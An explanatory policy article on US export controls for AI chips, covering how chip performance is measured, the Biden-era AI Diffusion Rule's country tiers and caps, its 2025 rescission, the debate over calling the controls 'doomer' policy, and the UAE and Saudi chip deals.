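# AI Chip Export Controls as "Doomer" Policy and the Rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule

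## AI chips, export controls and the people called doomers

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips. Export controls require a government license to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended license requirements for these chips to exports worldwide. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, said the rule's purpose was to protect "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, and some Trump administration officials describe such controls as the work of "doomers",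 meaning people in or near a movement that fears AI itself. Defenders reply that keeping strategic technology from China is ordinary security policy.

### Why chips are a point of control

A modern AI model is a very large set of learned numbers, called model weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Developers train a model by feeding it huge amounts of data and adjusting the weights a little after each batch. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Most of the individual multiplications do not depend on one another, so a machine can do thousands of them at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images for games, are good at this.

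AI developers use large and growing numbers of chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing demand of large models doubles every 6 to 10 months. Its own measurements show that the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's best data center chips doubles only about every 17 months, so developers have to buy more chips as well as better ones. By June 2025, Colossus, the computing cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, held 150,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that argues against such sales. Running a finished model also takes chips, because the hardware has to read through the model's weights again for each word or fragment of a word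 it produces, and a popular service does this for a great many users at the same time.

Few companies can supply this hardware. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's lead in performance, but not by enough to threaten its dominance, partly because Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, remains ahead of the alternatives. The American companies Google and Amazon also design AI chips. Nvidia owns no chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes its leading chips using lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns.

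A government with influence over those three companies therefore has influence over the supply of most of the world's best AI chips. Washington has direct authority over only one of them, so the controls have always involved diplomacy. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the United States negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to align their restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. The chip controls and the equipment controls also depend on each other. IFP expects China to make few advanced AI chips of its own, but only if the equipment controls hold.

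### How an export control works

Congress gave the Commerce Department its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS uses them to maintain the Commerce Control List, which covers "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. Each entry has a code, a technical description and a set of destinations for which an exporter needs a license from BIS before shipping. Advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090.

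A license requirement still allows the exports that officials approve, so much depends on the policy they follow when reviewing applications. Under a presumption of approval, they expect to grant the license. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. A presumption of denial leaves some room for approval, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in 2023, but exporters mostly don't apply. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. BIS estimated that the change would bring in 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

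BIS can also restrict exports to particular buyers. Its Entity List names foreign companies and individuals whose activities it considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy, and sellers need a license to supply them with dual-use goods and certain other items. The first Trump administration relied heavily on this list and put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on it. This method is weak because it covers only the parties named. In November 2020, Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium. BIS did not list Honor, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Honor was then free to resume partnerships with American suppliers.

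Factories in Asia make most advanced chips, but the foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. In 2020 BIS widened the rule to cover any firm in the world that used American technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei. In October 2022 it added provisions for advanced computing and supercomputers. Almost every advanced chip factory contains some American equipment, so the rule's potential reach is very wide, and allies know this. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that applying the rule broadly would be diplomatically and strategically risky.

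These tools handle remote access badly. They apply to the movement of physical goods, and a company in China that rents computing time in a foreign data center receives none. Del Sozzo and colleagues pointed out in January 2026 that export controls did not prevent remote access by Chinese users who were not themselves under sanctions.

### Measuring a chip

To control "advanced" chips BIS needs a number that separates them from ordinary ones. The number is total processing performance (TPP), and the text of entry 3A090 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines it as follows:

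TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The formula includes a 2 because the industry conventionally counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length offsets that advantage. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the resulting values.

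Take the H100. Nvidia's specification sheet gives its speed as 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros in the data, which Nvidia describes as doubling the standard rate. BIS counts only the standard, or dense, rate, so the relevant speed is half as high: 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's figure already counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, so all that remains is to multiply by the bit length:

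1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H100 runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8 bits, so multiplying its speed by the bit length gives the same score. That score is more than three times BIS's main threshold of 4,800.

TPP is a reasonable way to compare chips within one generation but is less accurate across generations. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can calculate in 4 bits, which by IFP's figures makes their TPP about 50% higher than it would be at 8 bits. But in late 2025 IFP found no developer benefiting from that extra speed in training, so comparing chips by TPP overstated Blackwell's lead over the H100 for training.

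### What the 2022 and 2023 rules restricted

The October 2022 rule required a license to send China any chip that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. That covered the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. The rule also restricted computers containing such chips, supercomputer projects and some chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, nearly identical chips with connection speeds cut to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS concluded that chips still legal under the rule could train AI models almost as well as the best ones, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. So in October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. The revised controls covered any data center chip with a TPP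 of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimeter was high enough. A lower tier of control began at 2,400 for less dense designs. BIS also extended the license requirement beyond China and Macau to other countries under US arms embargoes, to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, and to companies based in China or another embargoed country, or with a parent there, wherever they operate. Applications for China and the other embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, runs at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second by IFP's figures, for a TPP of 2,368.

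The official reason for these rules is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) cites weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, and says AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of all three. People who call the controls doomer policy are claiming that there are other motives behind the official reason, and the plausibility of this claim depends a good deal on whom they mean.

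### Effective altruists, AI safety and "doomers"

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical and philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per unit of effort. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. At first, effective altruists typically asked which charity saved the most lives per dollar. Part of the movement then applied the same arithmetic to catastrophes. If an event could kill everyone, making it even slightly less likely might do more good than a great deal of ordinary charity. Advanced AI came to rank high among such events.

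The AI safety movement looks for ways to ensure that advanced AI systems follow human instructions and respect human values. It overlaps with effective altruism, but some of its members have no connection with EA. Many effective altruists who took up this work did so at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the technology. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) criticizes this closeness, arguing that effective altruists are now too entangled with AI companies to restrain them and too willing to let AI systems inherit the future.

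Much of the movement's money for AI work has come from Open Philanthropy, the main EA-linked grantmaker on AI risk, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Its chief funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The dispute over chip controls is often about safety-aligned think tanks, policy institutes whose AI work depends substantially on funders or staff motivated by concern about catastrophic AI risk.

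"Doomer" is a pejorative for people who think advanced AI may destroy humanity. Taken literally, it would cover many people. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. In politics, the word is often used for anyone who favors restrictions on AI, a group whose members want quite different things.

Some of the people called doomers think AI could cause human extinction. Of these, some want to halt development, while others hope to make the systems safe as companies keep building them. A second group wants regulation for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as lost jobs, fraud or harm to children.

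Security hawks support chip controls mainly to limit China's military and economic power, and they generally want American AI to go faster. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the center-right American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026) argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes that China exploits. Wilkins (2026), who is unconvinced by the case for the controls, observes with some exasperation in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips* that support for this position in Congress runs from conservatives such as Brett Guthrie to progressives such as Ro Khanna. Nvidia has nonetheless applied the doomer label to a proposal from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who called it an "America First amendment". Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, also opposes the controls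 but disagrees with Nvidia about who is behind them, blaming China hawks and leading AI companies that want protection from competition.

These camps can overlap. Some people who worry about extinction also worry about China, and some favor compute governance, which means using control over computing hardware to monitor or limit the development of advanced AI. Supporters of compute governance focus on chips for the same reasons China hawks do. Chips are physical objects, developers need them in large numbers, and few companies can make them. Someone who wants the United States to outrun China and someone who wants everybody to slow down can therefore support the same license requirement, so that support is weak evidence of which goal a person has. A person's views on chips that stay in the United States are better evidence, because a hawk has no obvious reason to limit a domestic data center.

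## What the AI Diffusion Rule required

The AI Diffusion Rule restricted where chips could go outside the United States but did not limit how many a company could install inside the country. The rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has considered public comments. Exporters had until May 15 to comply, but they never had to because BIS told its officials that month not to enforce the rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Nobody knows how the rule would have worked in practice, so arguments about it have to rest on the text.

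### A license requirement for the whole world

The 2022 and 2023 controls had not restricted chip exports to most countries. The new rule required a license to export the H100, or any other chip in the top tier of entry 3A090, to any country. BIS also changed the foreign direct product rule so that the same requirement covered chips made in foreign factories.

BIS made the requirement worldwide because Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries that the earlier controls did not cover. Adding those countries one at a time had not worked well. The Carnegie Endowment points out that smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after BIS extended the controls in 2023, partly to stop chips from reaching China through the Middle East and Central Asia. A worldwide requirement would also let officials see where large numbers of chips were and who was using them.

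Several exceptions narrowed the license requirement. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers could go without a license to any country not under an arms embargo. Private companies could also receive chips to develop, manufacture or store them, which protected the supply chain. For all other exports, the rules depended on where the buyer was located and where its ultimate parent company was headquartered.

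### Three groups of countries

The favored group consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and ten members of the European Union (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). BIS picked places whose governments already worked to stop advanced technology from leaking and whose companies seemed likely to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests.

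Buyers based in these places needed no license, but they had to certify once that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that "no restrictions" applied to these sales, which is a slight overstatement given the certification. A buyer's parent company also had to be based in the group, so the Berlin office of an Indian company did not qualify.

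India was in the middle group, along with Israel, Poland, Switzerland, the Gulf states and every other country that was neither favored nor under an arms embargo. BIS would presume approval of license applications for a middle-group country until the chips it had licensed there since the start of 2025 reached a national cap of 790 million TPP, and would refuse applications after that. The cap was a single total for 2025 through 2027, and chips that failed or left the country stopped counting toward it. BIS could as much as double a country's cap if its government gave Washington satisfactory assurances that it would protect the chips.

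An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap converts into chips as follows:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

Because the cap limited total processing performance (TPP), newer, more powerful chips would use it up faster. A country could buy only about 25,000 chips with twice the H100's TPP.

The rule kept the existing presumption of denial for the arms-embargoed group. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists 22 members of the group, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. BIS treated Macau the same way.

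Buyers outside the embargoed group of countries did not need a license for small orders. Under the low-volume exception, each buyer could receive chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. According to the White House, these chips did not count toward the national cap. The buyer had to deal directly with an exporter, not a distributor, and certify that it had not already used up its allowance.

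### Validated data center operators

The rule created two kinds of "validated end user", data center operators that BIS had vetted in advance. A company that wanted to build on a larger scale could apply to become one.

Companies based in the favored group, including the big American cloud providers, could apply once for universal status and then build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed countries, giving BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. In return, they could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the favored group, and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could put up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, with at most 70,000 in any one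 of them.

Companies from the middle group could also get national status, but it covered one country at a time. Each operator had its own allowance in each country, separate from the national cap, and the allowance grew every quarter until 2027. BIS set the schedule so that an operator's chips would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster needed to train the most advanced models.

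| Allowance | Applied to | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | One buyer, each calendar year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| National cap | One country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| National cap after a government agreement | One country, 2025–2027 | up to 1.58 billion | about 99,800 |
| National operator, early 2025 | One company in one country | 633 million | about 40,000 |
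| National operator, end of 2025 | One company in one country | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| National operator, 2027 | One company in one country | 5.06 billion | about 319,900 |

The rule is inconsistent about whether approval required a commitment from a foreign government. The section on applications lets officials decide case by case whether to seek assurances from the host government, but the guidelines at the end make an arrangement between that government and the United States a condition for companies from the middle group. On the stricter reading, a company could meet every security standard and still fail to qualify because its government had no such arrangement.

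Those standards required both kinds of operator to meet the security controls that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. Server areas could not have windows, and each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to vet their staff, report their chip inventory twice a year and remove any dependence on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. They needed permission from BIS to train a model above the rule's computing threshold outside the favored group.

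### The control on model weights

That threshold came from a new entry on the control list, 4E091, which covered the weights of AI models. It applied to closed-weight models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) if training had taken 10^26 or more operations. BIS used the number of operations as a rough measure of capability and acknowledged that a better measure might emerge.

The technical notes explain how to count. Take a simple network with N weights. Running one piece of data through it takes N multiply-accumulate steps, or 2N operations. Working backward through the network to find out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore requires:

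operations = 6 × N × D

By this formula, a model with a trillion weights, all used at every step, would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion fragments of text.

At 16 bits, an H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that peak, the 49,900 H100s allowed under the national cap would reach 10^26 operations in just under two months, while the 1,700 allowed under the low-volume exception would need more than four and a half years. The exception was therefore safe by BIS's own standard, at least for a buyer that used it only once. Under the national cap, however, a country could have trained a model above the threshold by putting all its licensed chips in one cluster. BIS aimed to keep such countries behind the frontier, which it expected to keep advancing.

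Companies based in the favored group could receive controlled weights without a license and store them anywhere outside the embargoed countries if the facility met the security requirements. BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for other recipients, arguing that a single theft could be irreversible because anyone with the weights can copy them and send them around the world. A new foreign direct product rule extended the license requirement to weights produced abroad on controlled chips.

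BIS exempted all published weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being and knew of no open model above 10^26 operations. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open model, since there would be little reason to steal it. The effective threshold would therefore rise as open models improved, including Chinese ones. A developer could retrain an open model without bringing it under control if the retraining used no more than a quarter of the original operations or a fixed amount, whichever was higher. The fixed amount is 2 × 10^25 operations in the preamble and 2.5 × 10^25 in the control list. The rule placed no new restrictions on using even the most advanced models over the internet.

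### One buyer's options

A Polish company that runs a data center in Warsaw might want 1,500 H100s to rent to universities. The low-volume exception would cover the order, so the company would sign a certificate, and the exporter would file it with BIS and ship the chips.

If the Polish buyer's next order is for 10,000 chips, the exporter now needs a license and must attach a purchase order to the application. The order takes up a fifth of Poland's cap. BIS presumes approval but refuses if other Polish buyers have already filled the cap. The license generally lasts one year, while most export licenses last four.

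If the Polish government then reaches an agreement with Washington, the cap can double and the company can apply for national status. That status would let it hold about 100,000 H100s outside the cap by the end of 2025. To get it, the company's buildings, staff and suppliers first have to meet the American requirements, and the company normally has to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers.

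The Polish company could avoid all this by renting computing power in Warsaw from an American cloud provider with universal status. The provider could let it run AI models, but would need BIS's permission to let it train one above the threshold. The company could not expect to put the weights of a top American closed model on its own servers, but the American developer could keep them in its own secure facility in Warsaw and let the company use the model from there.

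### The reasons BIS gave

Most of the official reasons concerned rivalry with China and other adversaries. BIS wanted to stop chips from reaching them through third countries. It repeated the military and surveillance concerns behind the 2022 controls, such as electronic warfare and autonomous weapons. It also cited the Export Control Reform Act, under which national security requires American technological leadership. Defense One (2025) reported that a senior White House official told reporters American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, so "every minute counts".

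BIS also worried about frontier training abroad because it thought that large clusters outside the United States increased the risk of theft or diversion, even in allied countries. The White House added an economic reason, saying that it did not want to "offshore" the technology and wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". The plan also gave the United States leverage over its partners, since governments that wanted a bigger cap would have to align their policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy with American policy.

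The concern about weapons of mass destruction is harder to classify. BIS cited assessments by the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop such weapons. Its example was a terrorist organization that obtains the weights of an advanced model and so gains permanent access to its capabilities. This danger comes from what the models can do and would exist even without China. But it is still a danger of misuse by human enemies, and someone with no interest in the AI safety movement could take it just as seriously.

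One of BIS's reasons does come close to that movement's concerns. BIS wrote that a staged approach would allow "a fuller understanding of the risks" of each generation of models and time to develop "safety mitigations" before the largest clusters and most advanced weights spread worldwide. It also quoted Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, which warned that poorly protected systems could cause harm "even without malicious intent". The preamble does not mention human extinction or AI systems escaping human control.

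The safety reason also explains little of the design. An American company could train a model of any size at home without developing any mitigations, and the rule's geographic shares encouraged it to build there. The rule delayed the spread of advanced AI to other countries. That might allow more time for safety work, but it does not address the risk from a dangerous model in an American data center.

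### Objections to the design

Nvidia dismissed the rule as "sweeping overreach". Many of the technical complaints were about its complexity. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, predicted a "compliance nightmare" for everyone, including BIS, and singled out the decision to give India and the Solomon Islands the same cap. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, described how simple restrictions on China and a few other countries had become a "sweeping, interventionist framework" governing where chips could go and under what conditions.

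The White House replied that the overwhelming majority of orders fell below 1,700 chips and would become easier to fill. BIS expected the rule to generate only about 800 additional submissions. This is a fair answer for universities and hospitals, which rarely need more chips than that, but it does not help cloud companies planning large data centers, which buy a great many of the chips. Negotiating with each country separately might have been even slower. The Carnegie Endowment noted that officials had spent months helping to broker a single agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

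The choice of favored countries offended governments that considered themselves close allies. Israel and India complained about their exclusion. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members made the list, which left out Poland, Portugal and most of Eastern Europe. Carnegie saw little security benefit in excluding these European countries because it judged the risk of smuggling through them to be low. It also faulted BIS for not saying how a country could move from the middle group to the favored one. Defenders could point out that few countries would soon need more than the cap of 49,900 H100s, and Carnegie agreed. India was the main exception. But a country could still resent its second-class status even if it never reached the cap.

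The rule also gave large American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. Once an American operator had the equivalent of about 713,000 H100s worldwide, the 7% it could place in a middle-group country exceeded that country's national cap. The White House expected these shares to amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips". Local companies could seek national status, which would have given them a generous allowance by 2027, but they might have had to wait for their government to make a deal. American providers also had complaints. Carnegie thought the 7% limit did little for security, given the 25% limit and the other requirements, and recommended dropping it so that companies could decide where to build.

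Some critics thought the rule was too lax. A buyer could set up several shell companies, each claiming the low-volume exception, and accumulate a large cluster without applying for a license. BIS had tried to prevent this by counting all purchases under the ultimate parent company, but that works only if officials can identify the parent. Carnegie proposed cutting the exception to about 300 H100s a year at first.

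The most serious strategic objection was that the limits would push customers toward China. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy* called the rule well-intended but already stale, and warned that Chinese companies would offer "cheaper, unrestricted AI access" to countries frustrated by American policy. A week after BIS released the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. *Silent Saboteurs*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, described R1 as a feat of engineering that dramatically lowered the barrier to the spread of AI. If developers could do more with fewer chips, a rule limiting the number of chips would be less effective. By May 2025, *The Closing Window to Win*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, could also cite a Chinese chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C, which reportedly had 60% of the H100's performance on some important tasks in running models.

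Supporters thought the greater danger was China getting American chips. Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, told BIS in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the rule was "essential to winning strategic competition with China" and to curbing smuggling, and asked for a stronger version. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, endorsed the rule's security aims in *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) but acknowledged its risks. The rule also partly addressed the critics' concerns. It still let customers everywhere use American models over the internet, and it required operators that wanted large numbers of American chips to give up advanced Chinese ones. But operators would accept that condition only while the Chinese chips were clearly worse or hard to get. A Huawei chip with 60% of the H100's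 performance might be good enough for a customer who could not buy more H100s, if Huawei had any to spare.

A week before the compliance date, Carnegie recommended keeping the three groups of countries but admitting the whole European Union and Israel to the favored group, raising India's cap and doing more to stop smuggling. It warned that if Washington instead dropped the framework and tightened controls on whichever countries smugglers were using, smuggling would probably shift to other countries again.

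## The May 2025 rescission and the Gulf chip deals

The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule instead of revising it. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and replace it later. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule in the meantime.

### A rescission that left the text in place

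The announcement did not change the regulations. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) described it as a statement of intent, which BIS would formalize with a notice in the Federal Register. BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026. Four months earlier, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS acknowledged that the regulations still required a license for advanced chips worldwide. It was enforcing the requirement only for roughly the same countries as the 2023 controls, and for companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another embargoed country, wherever they operated. A company that shipped H100s to India without a license was therefore relying on a promise not to enforce a requirement that was still law.

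Exporters also had to work out what the promise covered. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that it had never stopped requiring licenses for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* explains that the promise did not affect this requirement because the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule.

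The announcement helped some countries in the middle group much more than others. A Polish company could again buy as many H100s as it liked without a license. Companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia still needed a license because the 2023 controls covered both countries, so Washington could still set conditions on each sale.

In its press release, the Commerce Department justified the rescission by saying the rule would have burdened companies with new requirements, held back American innovation and hurt relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Chip companies, cloud providers and the excluded governments had been making these objections since January. The release does not mention doomers, effective altruism or fear of AI. This omission is weak evidence of what officials privately believed, since agencies seldom speculate about their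 predecessors' motives in press releases, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, did make such accusations elsewhere.

### Guidance aimed at China

BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day, all concerning China. One was a policy statement on companies that supply chips, or rent out computing power, for training AI models. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a supplier might need a license if it knew that a customer would train a model for a company based in China or another embargoed country and that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS could put a foreign company on the Entity List for such training even if the company had broken no rule. The statement did little about ordinary commercial customers, because a data center operator in Malaysia that rented chips to a Chinese internet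 company could usually say truthfully that it knew of no military purpose.

BIS also published advice on smuggling. Its warning signs, according to Reed Smith, include a sudden jump in orders, a residential delivery address and a data center without the infrastructure to run the chips. BIS told exporters to vet new customers and to look especially hard at data centers able to supply more than 10 megawatts to servers with advanced chips. It suggested assurances that exporters could request from buyers, but did not require them.

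The guidance with the widest reach was about using Chinese chips. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) argues that any Chinese chip fast enough to fall under entry 3A090 was probably designed with American software or made on equipment that depends on American technology. The foreign direct product rule would then have required a license to send the design to the factory, and another to send the finished chip back to the designer. Without those licenses, the chip was the product of a violation. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, service or use an item knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it.

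BIS presumed that this applied to three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and warned of penalties up to imprisonment. It made an exception for people who obtained a chip only to test it. The original press release said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but in the guidance BIS warned only that using them "risks violating" the controls. BIS published an updated release within days, according to Akin Gump.

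Under the AI Diffusion Rule, large data center operators had to give up advanced Chinese chips to get American ones. In the new guidance, the administration threatened anyone who used such chips, even those who wanted nothing from the United States. It would have had little reason to do this if it simply thought chip controls were a mistake.

### The agreements in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi

President Trump was in Saudi Arabia when BIS made its announcement, at the start of a tour that included Qatar and the UAE. The day before, Saudi Arabia had launched an AI company called Humain, chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. Fortune's *White House could send U.S. AI chips to Emirati, Saudi firms* (2025) reported that Washington would probably give Humain access to hundreds of thousands of chips. Saudi Arabia in turn committed to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White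 House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025).

The Emirati agreement was more specific. On May 15 the two governments unveiled a plan for a 10-square-mile campus of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi that would draw 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that the power will come from nuclear, solar and gas plants. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, would build and run the campus with American partners. The governments reserved its computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and agreed to strengthen checks on customers' identities. A week later, G42 and its partners announced Stargate UAE, the first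 gigawatt of the campus. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) names the partners as OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank.

The chip numbers came from unnamed people familiar with the talks. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported a draft under which the UAE could import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year through 2027. One-fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the country. The arrangement might last until 2030, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). American officials had earlier considered a limit of about 100,000 a year. *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (The Star, 2025) reported that some of them thought Washington had received too little in return for the increase.

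### The reported volume against the national cap

The UAE's national cap under the AI Diffusion Rule would have been about 49,900 H100s for 2025 through 2027. Counting every chip in the draft deal as an H100, which understates the total because the buyers wanted newer chips, gives:

3 × 500,000 = 1,500,000 chips

1,500,000 ÷ 49,900 ≈ 30

The draft would therefore have allowed at least 30 times the ordinary cap, or 15 times the doubled cap. The UAE would have used up the ordinary cap in about five weeks.

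A more realistic estimate for the whole deal is much higher, at the equivalent of 5 million to 7.5 million H100s, or 100 to 150 times the ordinary cap. Hawkins and colleagues were told that G42's fifth would equal 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal, and the estimate assumes that the American companies would buy the same kinds of chips.

This comparison slightly understates what the rule allowed, because vetted operators could build outside the cap. By 2027 a company with national status could have held the equivalent of about 319,900 H100s in one country. Four times that is about 1.28 million, which is consistent with Hawkins and colleagues, whose sources said G42 would get around four times what the rule allowed. American companies with universal status could have placed up to 7% of their computing power in the UAE. Their share of the draft deal was 1.2 million chips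 over three years, so they would have needed a combined worldwide stock of about 17 million comparable chips to stay within that limit. For comparison, xAI's Colossus cluster had 230,000 chips in June 2025.

### Licenses and deliveries through 2026

The chips arrived much more slowly than the draft suggested. The Commerce Department granted the first licenses in autumn 2025. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers in the UAE, including Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). G42 received nothing in this round, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* noted.

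In November 2025 the department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced chip. The GB300 has well over one and a half times the H100's TPP, so G42's first license alone would have exceeded the UAE's ordinary cap under the old rule. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt campus would need roughly 500,000 chips, or about 2 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use only 70 megawatts of a planned 5-gigawatt campus.

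The UAE's ambassador in Washington confirmed the first delivery of advanced Nvidia chips in May 2026, a year after the agreement. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts of the campus should start operating before the end of the year. That would power about 100,000 chips, a fifth of what the draft deal allowed in one year. Importing all 500,000 would require a gigawatt of new data centers every year, so construction might have kept the UAE below its quota even if Washington had approved every license at once.

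By then, Washington had stopped requiring many of those licenses. A BIS rule that took effect on July 10, 2026 lets three kinds of recipient in the UAE obtain advanced chips without them:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

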